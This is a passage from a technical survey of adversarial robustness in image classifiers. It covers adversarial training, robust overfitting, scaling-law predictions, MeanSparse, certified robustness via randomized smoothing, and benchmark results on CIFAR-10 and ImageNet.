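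In the first results, the best agent on research code broke 21% of those defences, and a different agent broke 75% of the course exercises. In the conference version later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. These agents all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

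Many of the agents' failures to break defences had little to do with robustness. In the first results, the best agent got only 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a form it could attack, and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Some of the remaining attacks failed because the defences masked their gradients, and the agent never found a way around this.

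A successful attack in this benchmark does not definitively break the defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have simplified some defences or used poor settings for them. The threshold for counting a defence as broken is also lenient towards the defence. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% under attack counts as unbroken, even though the agent has found adversarial examples for 40% of the pictures.

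## WideResNets trained against attacks on CIFAR-10

The two ICLR 2018 defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples. This method has since produced the strongest empirical results on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* counts 98 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's table for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%.

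### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss that ordinary training minimises with the largest loss an attacker could cause near each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

D is the distribution of labelled images and S the set of permitted changes. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. For their CIFAR-10 network, the training loop ran as follows:

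1. Take a batch of training images, randomly cropped and flipped.
2. Move each image to a random point within eight levels of the original.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of two levels each, which raise the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and change the weights to lower that loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, using the new weights.

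Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this dependence when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in the experiments.

A low enough maximum loss in the formula would prove that the classifier is robust at an image. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so if the true maximum is below ln 2 (about 0.69), p is above one half everywhere in the permitted region. PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so a low loss after PGD doesn't prove robustness.

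The attack adds a lot of computation to training. In Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training step with ten steps of the PGD attack takes as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about three for an ordinary training step.

Single-step FGSM takes less compute than PGD, but training with it can fail. When Mądry and colleagues used it at a large ε, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and had no robustness to PGD. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes such failures to shortcuts that only look like robustness. In one of Lin's runs, at ε = 16/255, robustness collapsed in the ninth pass through the data.

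The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images.

### How the first results held up

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Adversarial examples made on a normally trained copy reduced the network's accuracy only to 86.0%. The researchers called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

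Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same defence with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.14% on clean images. Better attacks had therefore lowered the figure by less than two points in three years. By contrast, adaptive attacks removed most of the apparent robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

In a later experiment in *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained the same ResNet-18 design with and without PGD attacks at 8/255. The table compares the two models' CIFAR-10 accuracy at each perturbation limit under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack.

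| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 49.12% |

The adversarially trained network is about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images than the normally trained one, but far more accurate under attack, even when the attack can change each pixel value by only one level (1/255). Its accuracy falls gradually as attacks exceed the limit used in training, reaching 11.97% at 16/255.

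### Robust overfitting

Under attack, adversarially trained networks classify their training images much more accurately than new ones. Amini and colleagues measured this difference for a leading WRN-70-16. Its clean accuracy was 99.37% on the training images and 93.26% on the test images, a difference of about six points. Under APGD with the usual loss, its accuracy was 94.69% on the training images and 73.45% on the test images, a difference of about 21 points.

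In robust overfitting, a related problem, robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Lin attributes this to networks memorising particular training patterns, and finds the same memorisation in ordinary overfitting and in the collapse of single-step training.

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best point in training. Amini and colleagues chose the epoch at which each of their ResNet-18s had the highest accuracy under PGD on the test set. This slightly inflates the measured robustness, because the same images are used for the final measurement. Softer training labels can also help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a network to be completely certain of the given label often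 causes robust overfitting, and that softening the labels with the network's own predictions reduces it.

### Why robust learning may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for robustness. A simplified version of their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and images x with d pixel values. Pixel value i is yθᵢ plus random noise of size σ, where θᵢ is either 1 or −1. The learner doesn't know θ, so it computes an estimate w by averaging yx over n labelled examples, with an error of about σ/√n in each entry. It then classifies a new image x by the sign of w·x.

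On a clean image, the correct class leads by about d, and the errors in w mostly cancel across the pixels. An attacker who can shift every value by ε reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. Here the errors don't cancel, because they make the entries larger on average whichever sign they have. When the errors dominate, the sum is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the lead survives only if

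$$n\gtrsim 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 .$$

With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 3.7, a single training example is enough to classify nearly every clean image correctly. But an attacker with ε = 0.4 can remove about 1.2 times the average lead, so most images are misclassified. With 16 training examples, the same attacker can remove only about 45% of the average lead, and nearly every image is still classified correctly.

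One example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ is at most a small multiple of d^¼. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth, up to a logarithmic factor.

The result depends on the distribution of the data. In a second model, where every pixel takes one of two values, rounding the pixels removes the need for extra examples. This may partly explain why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white digits, has been much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. The theory doesn't give the number of photographs CIFAR-10 requires, but it predicts that extra data should help robustness more than clean accuracy.

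### Which changes raised the score

Networks on the leaderboard usually differ in several ways at once, so the best evidence comes from comparing pairs that are alike in most ways. The first three rows of the table use AutoAttack results from Croce and colleagues, and the last uses APGD results from Amini and colleagues.

| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
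| Generated images and CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 64.20% |
| 106 layers instead of 70 | Width 16, generated images | 64.20% | 64.58% |
| TRADES loss instead of PGD training | ResNet-18 | 49.12% | 47.03% |

Extra real images gave the largest gain in robust accuracy, 8.73 points. These images usually come from a large unlabelled collection, which an ordinary classifier labels first. Clean accuracy rose less, from 85.29% to 91.10%, as expected from Schmidt and colleagues' argument.

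The comparison for generated images isn't fully controlled, because the later network also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. In a closer comparison, both networks used CutMix. The one trained with extra real images reached 66.56%, and the one trained with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, reached 64.20%. The generated images were therefore nearly as useful as the real ones. With better diffusion models and more images, the same architecture reached 70.69% in 2023.

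Making the network larger with the same data had much less effect. Adding 36 layers gained 0.38 percentage points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. Mądry and colleagues found that capacity matters, but these networks were already far larger than those for which training fails.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

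$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL measures how far the network's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and β sets the weight of this term. In the ResNet-18 comparison, TRADES gave lower accuracy than PGD training both on clean images (83.01% against 84.59%) and under attack. But Amini and colleagues set β to 0.6, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 5 for their strongest networks, so the test probably doesn't show TRADES at its best. The comparison also gives no evidence that the loss function alone produced the progress on the leaderboard.

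### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more generated images could take this approach. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven sets of images of different quality. They then fitted the test loss with a formula that language-model researchers use for the same purpose:

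$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and α and β here are fitted exponents. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E' is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B' and E' depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator.

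With good images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.52. Ten times the compute means about three times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the WRN-70-16. Their largest run, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, set a record of 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

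The fit also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. On 25,000 current GPUs, this would take roughly 3,000 years.

The ceiling is much less certain than the advice about network size, which Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed by training new networks. It is an extrapolation from scores of around 70% and depends on the form of the equation. For one set of images, two versions of the formula that include a floor give a lowest possible loss of 0.56 and 0.55. A simpler power law without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below both floors. The data from these runs don't show whether the floor exists.

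### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a ceiling by testing whether people could classify the attacked images. The record network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the originals.

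On average, the people labelled 64% of the altered images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the originals. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence. People mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which are only 32×32 pixels, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The altered images were designed to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further. There were only three raters, all from the team that proposed the ceiling, so they had a stake in the result.

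The finding about individual images is more convincing. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. In the rest, the object had become too unclear to recognise.

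This contradicts the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. When a network relies on features similar to those people use, an attacker has to change those features to fool it. One altered image is labelled "horse", but people disagreed that it showed one. A guarantee at 8/255 for the original image would require the network to keep answering "horse" for the altered one. For some images, then, the guarantee would require an answer that people consider wrong.

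Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 images it gets wrong still show the right object, and they make up 19% of the test set. Invalid images may therefore make a perfect score impossible, but they don't account for most of the current errors.

### MeanSparse

The current record builds on the same WRN-94-16. Amini and colleagues left its weights as they were and added a small operation before every activation function, the step that makes each layer non-linear. One pass through the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, meaning the output of one filter. The operation then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

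$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2, every value from 0.3 to 0.5 becomes 0.4, while a value of 0.62 is unchanged. The idea is that common values near the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them. All channels share the same α, which Amini and colleagues choose by trying several values. On another leading network, accuracy under APGD rose from 73.87% to 74.74% at α = 0.25 and fell to 72.37% at α = 0.5, where the operation also removed useful information.

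On the WRN-94-16, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 157 images. Clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%.

Inside the band around the mean, the output doesn't change with the input, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they tested for the problem in two ways on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. One test used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α = 0.2, which suggests that masking doesn't explain the whole gain. But Square Attack is much weaker than APGD against this network, so it could miss many adversarial examples.

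They also designed an adaptive attack, which maximises

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\sum_i\big\|m_i\odot(z_i-z_i^{\delta})\big\|_p^q .$$

Here zᵢ and zᵢ^δ are the values entering the i-th added operation for the original and altered images, and the mask mᵢ selects the values that the operation blocks on the original. The penalty steers the attack towards changes that MeanSparse does not block. With α = 0.2, MeanSparse kept most of its accuracy gain under the adaptive attack. Accuracy was 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD and 53.56% under the adaptive attack, compared with 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse.

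This attack still computes gradients through the flat part of the operation, where they are zero. BPDA would instead compute gradients as if the operation passed every value through unchanged. Another option is to create adversarial examples on the original network and test them on the modified one, as Zhang and colleagues did against CrossMax. Amini and colleagues report neither test, and their adaptive results are for the ResNet-18 rather than the record network. The 75.28% is therefore less certain than the 73.71% before it. Even if masking accounted for the entire gain, the original WRN-94-16 would keep its earlier score.

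### Since the record

No one appears to have published an attack that lowers the 75.28%, or a network that beats it on the same test. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still ranked MeanSparse first among RobustBench's 98 models, the newest of which date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 as its top-ranked CIFAR-10 model. That paper tested networks on a quarter of the test images with a shortened AutoAttack, so its scores aren't directly comparable with RobustBench's.

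Recent work has often focused on additions to smaller networks that need little extra computation. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales a network's internal activations, and raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy rose about three times as much, from 49.12% to 58.66%. The module seems to have made PGD less effective and the network somewhat more robust, even though Gonçalves and colleagues designed it to avoid gradient masking.

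Stronger tests have barely changed the measured accuracy of conventional adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran a longer chain of attacks on two leading 70-layer networks. Their accuracy fell from 71.10% to 71.00% and from 70.70% to 70.57%. If many more adversarial examples existed within the limit, the additional attacks would probably have found more than about a dozen per network. However, the attacks share some methods, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

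Adversarial training itself supplies no certificates. Without a separate proof for any test image, the record network's guarantee gap is the full 75.28 points.

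## ResNet-50 trained against attacks on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes far more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Each image has 49 times as many values, and every attack step adds another forward and backward pass through the network. Researchers therefore usually take one to three attack steps per image, compared with the seven Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and train against a smaller ℓ∞ limit, normally 4/255.

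Later studies regularly compare their networks with a ResNet-50 that Hadi Salman and colleagues released in 2020. Li, Liu and colleagues (*PartImageNet++ Dataset*, 2026) tested it alongside four ResNet-50s from groups led by Xiaofeng Mao, Yutong Bai, Edoardo Debenedetti and Chang Liu, and two of their own. They ran AutoAttack on 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, because RobustBench's set of 5,000 has no images for three classes.

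| ResNet-50 trained by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Salman | 63.9% | 35.9% |
| Mao | 64.7% | 34.3% |
| Bai | 67.8% | 36.6% |
| Debenedetti | 66.8% | 35.6% |
| Liu | 65.5% | 32.6% |
| Li, class labels only | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Li, class labels and object parts | 67.8% | 39.1% |

An undefended ResNet-50 scores 0.00% at this limit, so adversarial training makes a large difference. But progress has been slow since 2020. The best network in the table is only 3.2 points more robust than Salman's.

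Out of every 1,000 photographs, Salman's network misclassifies 361 without any attack and another 280 under AutoAttack. It classifies the remaining 359 correctly even under AutoAttack, but they have no certificate, so it is unknown whether another attack could succeed.

Li and colleagues raised accuracy under attack by training the network to recognise the parts of objects. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts such as heads, wheels and handles in 100 training images per class. A segmentation network then labelled the parts in the rest of the training set. During adversarial training, small extra layers predicted the parts from the ResNet's internal activations, and the researchers removed these layers afterwards. This added one percentage point at 4/255. With the hand-drawn labels alone, accuracy under attack was only 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the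 few images that had them.

Other measurements of Salman's network differ from those in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports 65.88% clean accuracy and 33.18% under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. A 2023 comparison of robust models by Liu and colleagues reports 65.5% and 36.9% on 1,000 images. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, which could account for Liu's result. Sampling is a less likely explanation for the 5,000-image result, where clean accuracy is higher than in the table but robust accuracy is lower, so the groups may not have used identical weights. The robust accuracy of this ResNet-50 is around 35%, and I would not read much into differences of a point or two between papers.

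### Depth, training recipe and data

Deeper ResNets do considerably better. Liu and colleagues trained three ResNets against attacks of size 4/255 and tested them on the same 1,000 images. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 reached 34.1% accuracy, ResNet-101 reached 42.2%, and ResNet-152 reached 46.7%. ResNet-101's clean accuracy was 71.0%.

The same study reports 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a modernised convolutional network descended from ResNet, and 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. ConvNeXt-L's 18-point lead over ResNet-101 can't be credited to its architecture, because it also has more than four times as many parameters. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the training differed too. ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with an older optimiser, while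 the two larger networks had 300 passes through the data and stronger augmentation.

Singh and colleagues separated some of these influences by changing the recipe one step at a time. Their ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters, slightly more than ResNet-50's 25 million.

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, simple cropping, 50 passes | 64.0% | 37.1% |
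| Starting from an ordinary trained network | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| Adding heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% |

With the basic recipe, ConvNeXt-T is about as robust as the ResNet-50s. The other 11.5 points come from changes in training, with the architecture held fixed. The steps also depend on one another. Training from random weights failed with heavy augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training pictures. The strength of the training attack mattered much less. In a 50-pass comparison on a variant of the network, going from one attack step to two added 1.1 points.

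Results for Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, vary even more. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained one for ten passes through the data and reached 38.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.42% for another group's Swin-B, trained without strong augmentation. Liu and colleagues reached 57.3% with the longer recipe and tested its ingredients separately on Swin-S, an even smaller network. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

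None of these experiments trains a ResNet-50 with the full ConvNeXt recipe. Li and colleagues improved the recipe for their ResNet-50 and replaced its activation function with a smoother one, but reached only 38.1%. Either their recipe lacked something important, or the newer architectures benefit more from the same training. If the newer architectures do benefit more, architecture matters after all, but a comparison under basic training doesn't show it.

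Larger datasets have helped little so far. Liu and colleagues found that starting from a Swin-B trained on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy under attack only from 57.3% to 57.4%. Singh and colleagues also found no additional benefit. Starting from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, lowered a vision transformer's accuracy under attack from 49.7% to 42.8%. But these experiments used the extra data only to set the starting weights, then ran adversarial training on ordinary ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the large gain came from attacking the extra images during training. The leaderboard has almost no evidence on whether this would also work on ImageNet, since 29 of its 30 ImageNet models use no extra data.

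*VanillaBench* lists a Swin-L with MeanSparse, the operation that flattens small variations inside a network, as the most robust of those 30. Its accuracy is 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. RobustBench's newest models date from 2024, so a later or larger network may well be more robust.

The 62.12% may also be too high. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leaderboard lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an adaptive attack that uses BPDA to get past the flattened regions. The same network without MeanSparse scores 42.66%, so the adaptive attack removed the entire gain. If this also happens on ImageNet, the score would fall to roughly that of a Swin-L without MeanSparse. The CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% is less certain for the same reason.

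### Attacks outside the trained limit

A network trained at 4/255 keeps some robustness at larger limits. Li and colleagues measured 13.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the ResNet-50 that Salman's group trained at 4/255. The group's version trained at 8/255 reached 19.7% at that limit in tests by Singh and colleagues, but its clean accuracy is only 54.9%, about nine points below that of the 4/255 version.

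The decline is gradual in stronger networks too. A ConvNeXt-B tested by Singh and colleagues fell from 75.9% accuracy on clean images to 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Training at a very large limit can reduce accuracy against attacks with a small one. Liu and colleagues compared their own ResNet-152 with one that another group had trained at 16/255. The other group's network was more accurate at 8/255, but at 4/255 it scored 41.0%, compared with 46.7% for Liu and colleagues' network.

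When Singh and colleagues enlarged the input to ConvNeXt-B from 224 to 256 pixels a side, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose to 57.3%. By the linear argument it should have fallen, because a larger picture gives an attacker more values to change by the same amount. The extra detail evidently helped the network more than the extra values helped the attacker. At 8/255 and 320 pixels, the attacker gained more, and robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.9%.

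Training against ℓ∞ changes protects a network less well against attacks limited in other norms. Singh and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Moving every value of a photograph by 4/255 far exceeds both limits, with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 length of about 2,360. But an ℓ1 limit of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels completely white, and adversarial training at 4/255 never includes changes that large to any pixel. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

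| Network | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman's ResNet-50 | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |

An attacker who can choose among the three norms would reduce this ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.82% or less. On their own images, Li and colleagues measured its accuracy at 13.7% under ℓ2 attacks and 2.0% under ℓ1 attacks. Their own network, which uses object parts, kept 24.3% and 6.2%.

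The stem is the part of a network that first processes the pixels. ConvNeXt's stem normally cuts the picture into separate 4×4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced it with two layers of overlapping 3×3 filters. The change hardly affected robustness to the attacks used in training, but it added about ten points under each of the other norms. They leave the reason open.

ResNet-50 begins with 7×7 filters, which might help to explain its poor results, though the study did not test this. In one set of trials, a ConvNeXt-T whose stem also began with 7×7 filters scored 38.8% under ℓ2 attacks, while one that began with 3×3 filters scored 47.8%. The advantage of 3×3 over 5×5 filters became negligible when both networks had ordinary training before adversarial training.

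Higher accuracy at the attack limit used in training doesn't guarantee higher accuracy at other limits. Heavy augmentation raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of the standard ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points and lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3. A network can be trained against several norms at once, but according to Singh and colleagues it is then weaker under each norm than a network trained for that norm alone.

Adversarial training can make a network less robust to accidental damage. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, where the ordinary network scored 23.3 and the adversarially trained one 15.3 (higher is better). On paintings, sketches and other renditions, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3%. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which helps them recognise a drawing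 of a dog but not a blurred photograph of one.

Reznik and colleagues tested much larger changes. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two robust networks choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and a vision transformer each matched the human choices about half the time, but this is weak evidence because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their scores had to average 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks can therefore withstand attacks within a small limit and still place the boundaries between classes differently from people.

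### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench*, a preprint from July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 models in RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The difference depends heavily on which ordinary networks are used, so the preprint uses several reference points, including the best and the median ordinary model on a public leaderboard, the best model available in the year the robust one appeared, and an ordinary network with the same or a closely related architecture. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy in percentage points.

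| Test | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

For someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model, the natural comparison is with the best ordinary model, since they are free to change architecture. The last column, which uses matched ordinary networks, is more useful for judging the effect of adversarial training itself. According to the preprint, every ImageNet match has the same architecture as the robust network. Across the whole benchmark, about half of the matches are only to a related network. When the preprint excludes those, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points.

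The average loss of 8.52 points is probably a slight underestimate, because the preprint seems to have counted the undefended ResNet-50 as one of its 30 robust models. Its ImageNet results range from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39, and that gain is exactly the difference between the 76.52% accuracy that RobustBench lists for the undefended network and the 76.13% usually published for it. Without that model, the average loss would be about 8.8 points. The preprint's figure captions also contradict its tables in places. One caption puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64%, while the tables give an average of 87.49%.

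The clean accuracy lost through adversarial training is measured against an ordinary network of the same architecture, so it depends on how that network was trained. *VanillaBench* deliberately uses the original published weights for many ImageNet networks instead of newer ones trained with improved recipes, which makes the loss look smaller. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B, a vision transformer, that has 73.4% clean accuracy. This is 2.4 points below an ordinary ViT-B trained on standard ImageNet and 11.2 points below one first trained on ImageNet-21k.

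### Whether the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, argued that the loss of accuracy is inherent and not just a product of poor training. A small example with two classes, +1 and −1, shows how that can happen. Each image has one strong feature, which has the correct sign in 95% of images and which the attacker cannot reverse, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise of size 1.

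Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses them is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the image's weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

No cleverer combination of the features can escape this. Take an image of class +1 whose strong feature is correct, and attack it. Its features now follow the same distribution as those of an unaltered image of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier can beat 95% clean accuracy only by getting some of those unaltered images right, and it then fails on their attacked counterparts, which are 19 times as common. If δ is its error rate on clean images,

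$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta .$$

In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Robustness here lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, however much data or computation is available.

The conclusion depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features and lose no accuracy. For photographs, a change of 4/255 should not change the true label, so a classifier that always gave the true label would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do on ImageNet. There the loss of accuracy may come from the difficulty of learning robust features, which is also what one would expect from Schmidt and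 colleagues' argument about sample size.

*VanillaBench* cites several papers that argue for reconciling accuracy and robustness, through better training or a different definition of robustness. Much of the ImageNet evidence supports them. Su and colleagues found that the more accurate of the leading undefended networks tended to be easier to fool, but accuracy and robustness mostly improve together among adversarially trained networks. The recipe that Singh and colleagues used for ConvNeXt-T raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 11.5. Deeper ResNets also lost less clean accuracy when Liu and colleagues trained them adversarially. The loss on the full validation set was 9.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ResNet-101 and 5.8 for ResNet-152.

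Combining an accurate network with a robust one can recover clean accuracy without further training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one such system, MixedNUTS, at 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% under the strongest attack tried on it. The leading purely adversarially trained network has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the mixture gains nearly eight percentage points of clean accuracy and loses about one under attack.

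These gains show that earlier networks were well short of any limit, but training a given network to be more robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. When Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255 and trained it for another 25 passes at 8/255, its clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.7%. The ten most robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* average 77.94% on clean images, which is 4.56 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data and 13.06 points below the best.

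## ResNet-50 with random noise: guarantees by statistical test

Adversarial training gives a ResNet-50 up to about 39% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but it doesn't supply a proof for any image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture, to obtain certificates for a ResNet-50 at full ImageNet resolution. The system returns the label that the network gives most often:

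$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here f is the base network and g is the smoothed classifier, or the vote. The noise η is Gaussian, drawn independently for each pixel value with standard deviation σ, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, while the certified changes have lengths of about 1. The distributions of noisy copies before and after such a small change overlap, so the change can alter only a limited share of the votes.

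### From a share of the votes to a radius

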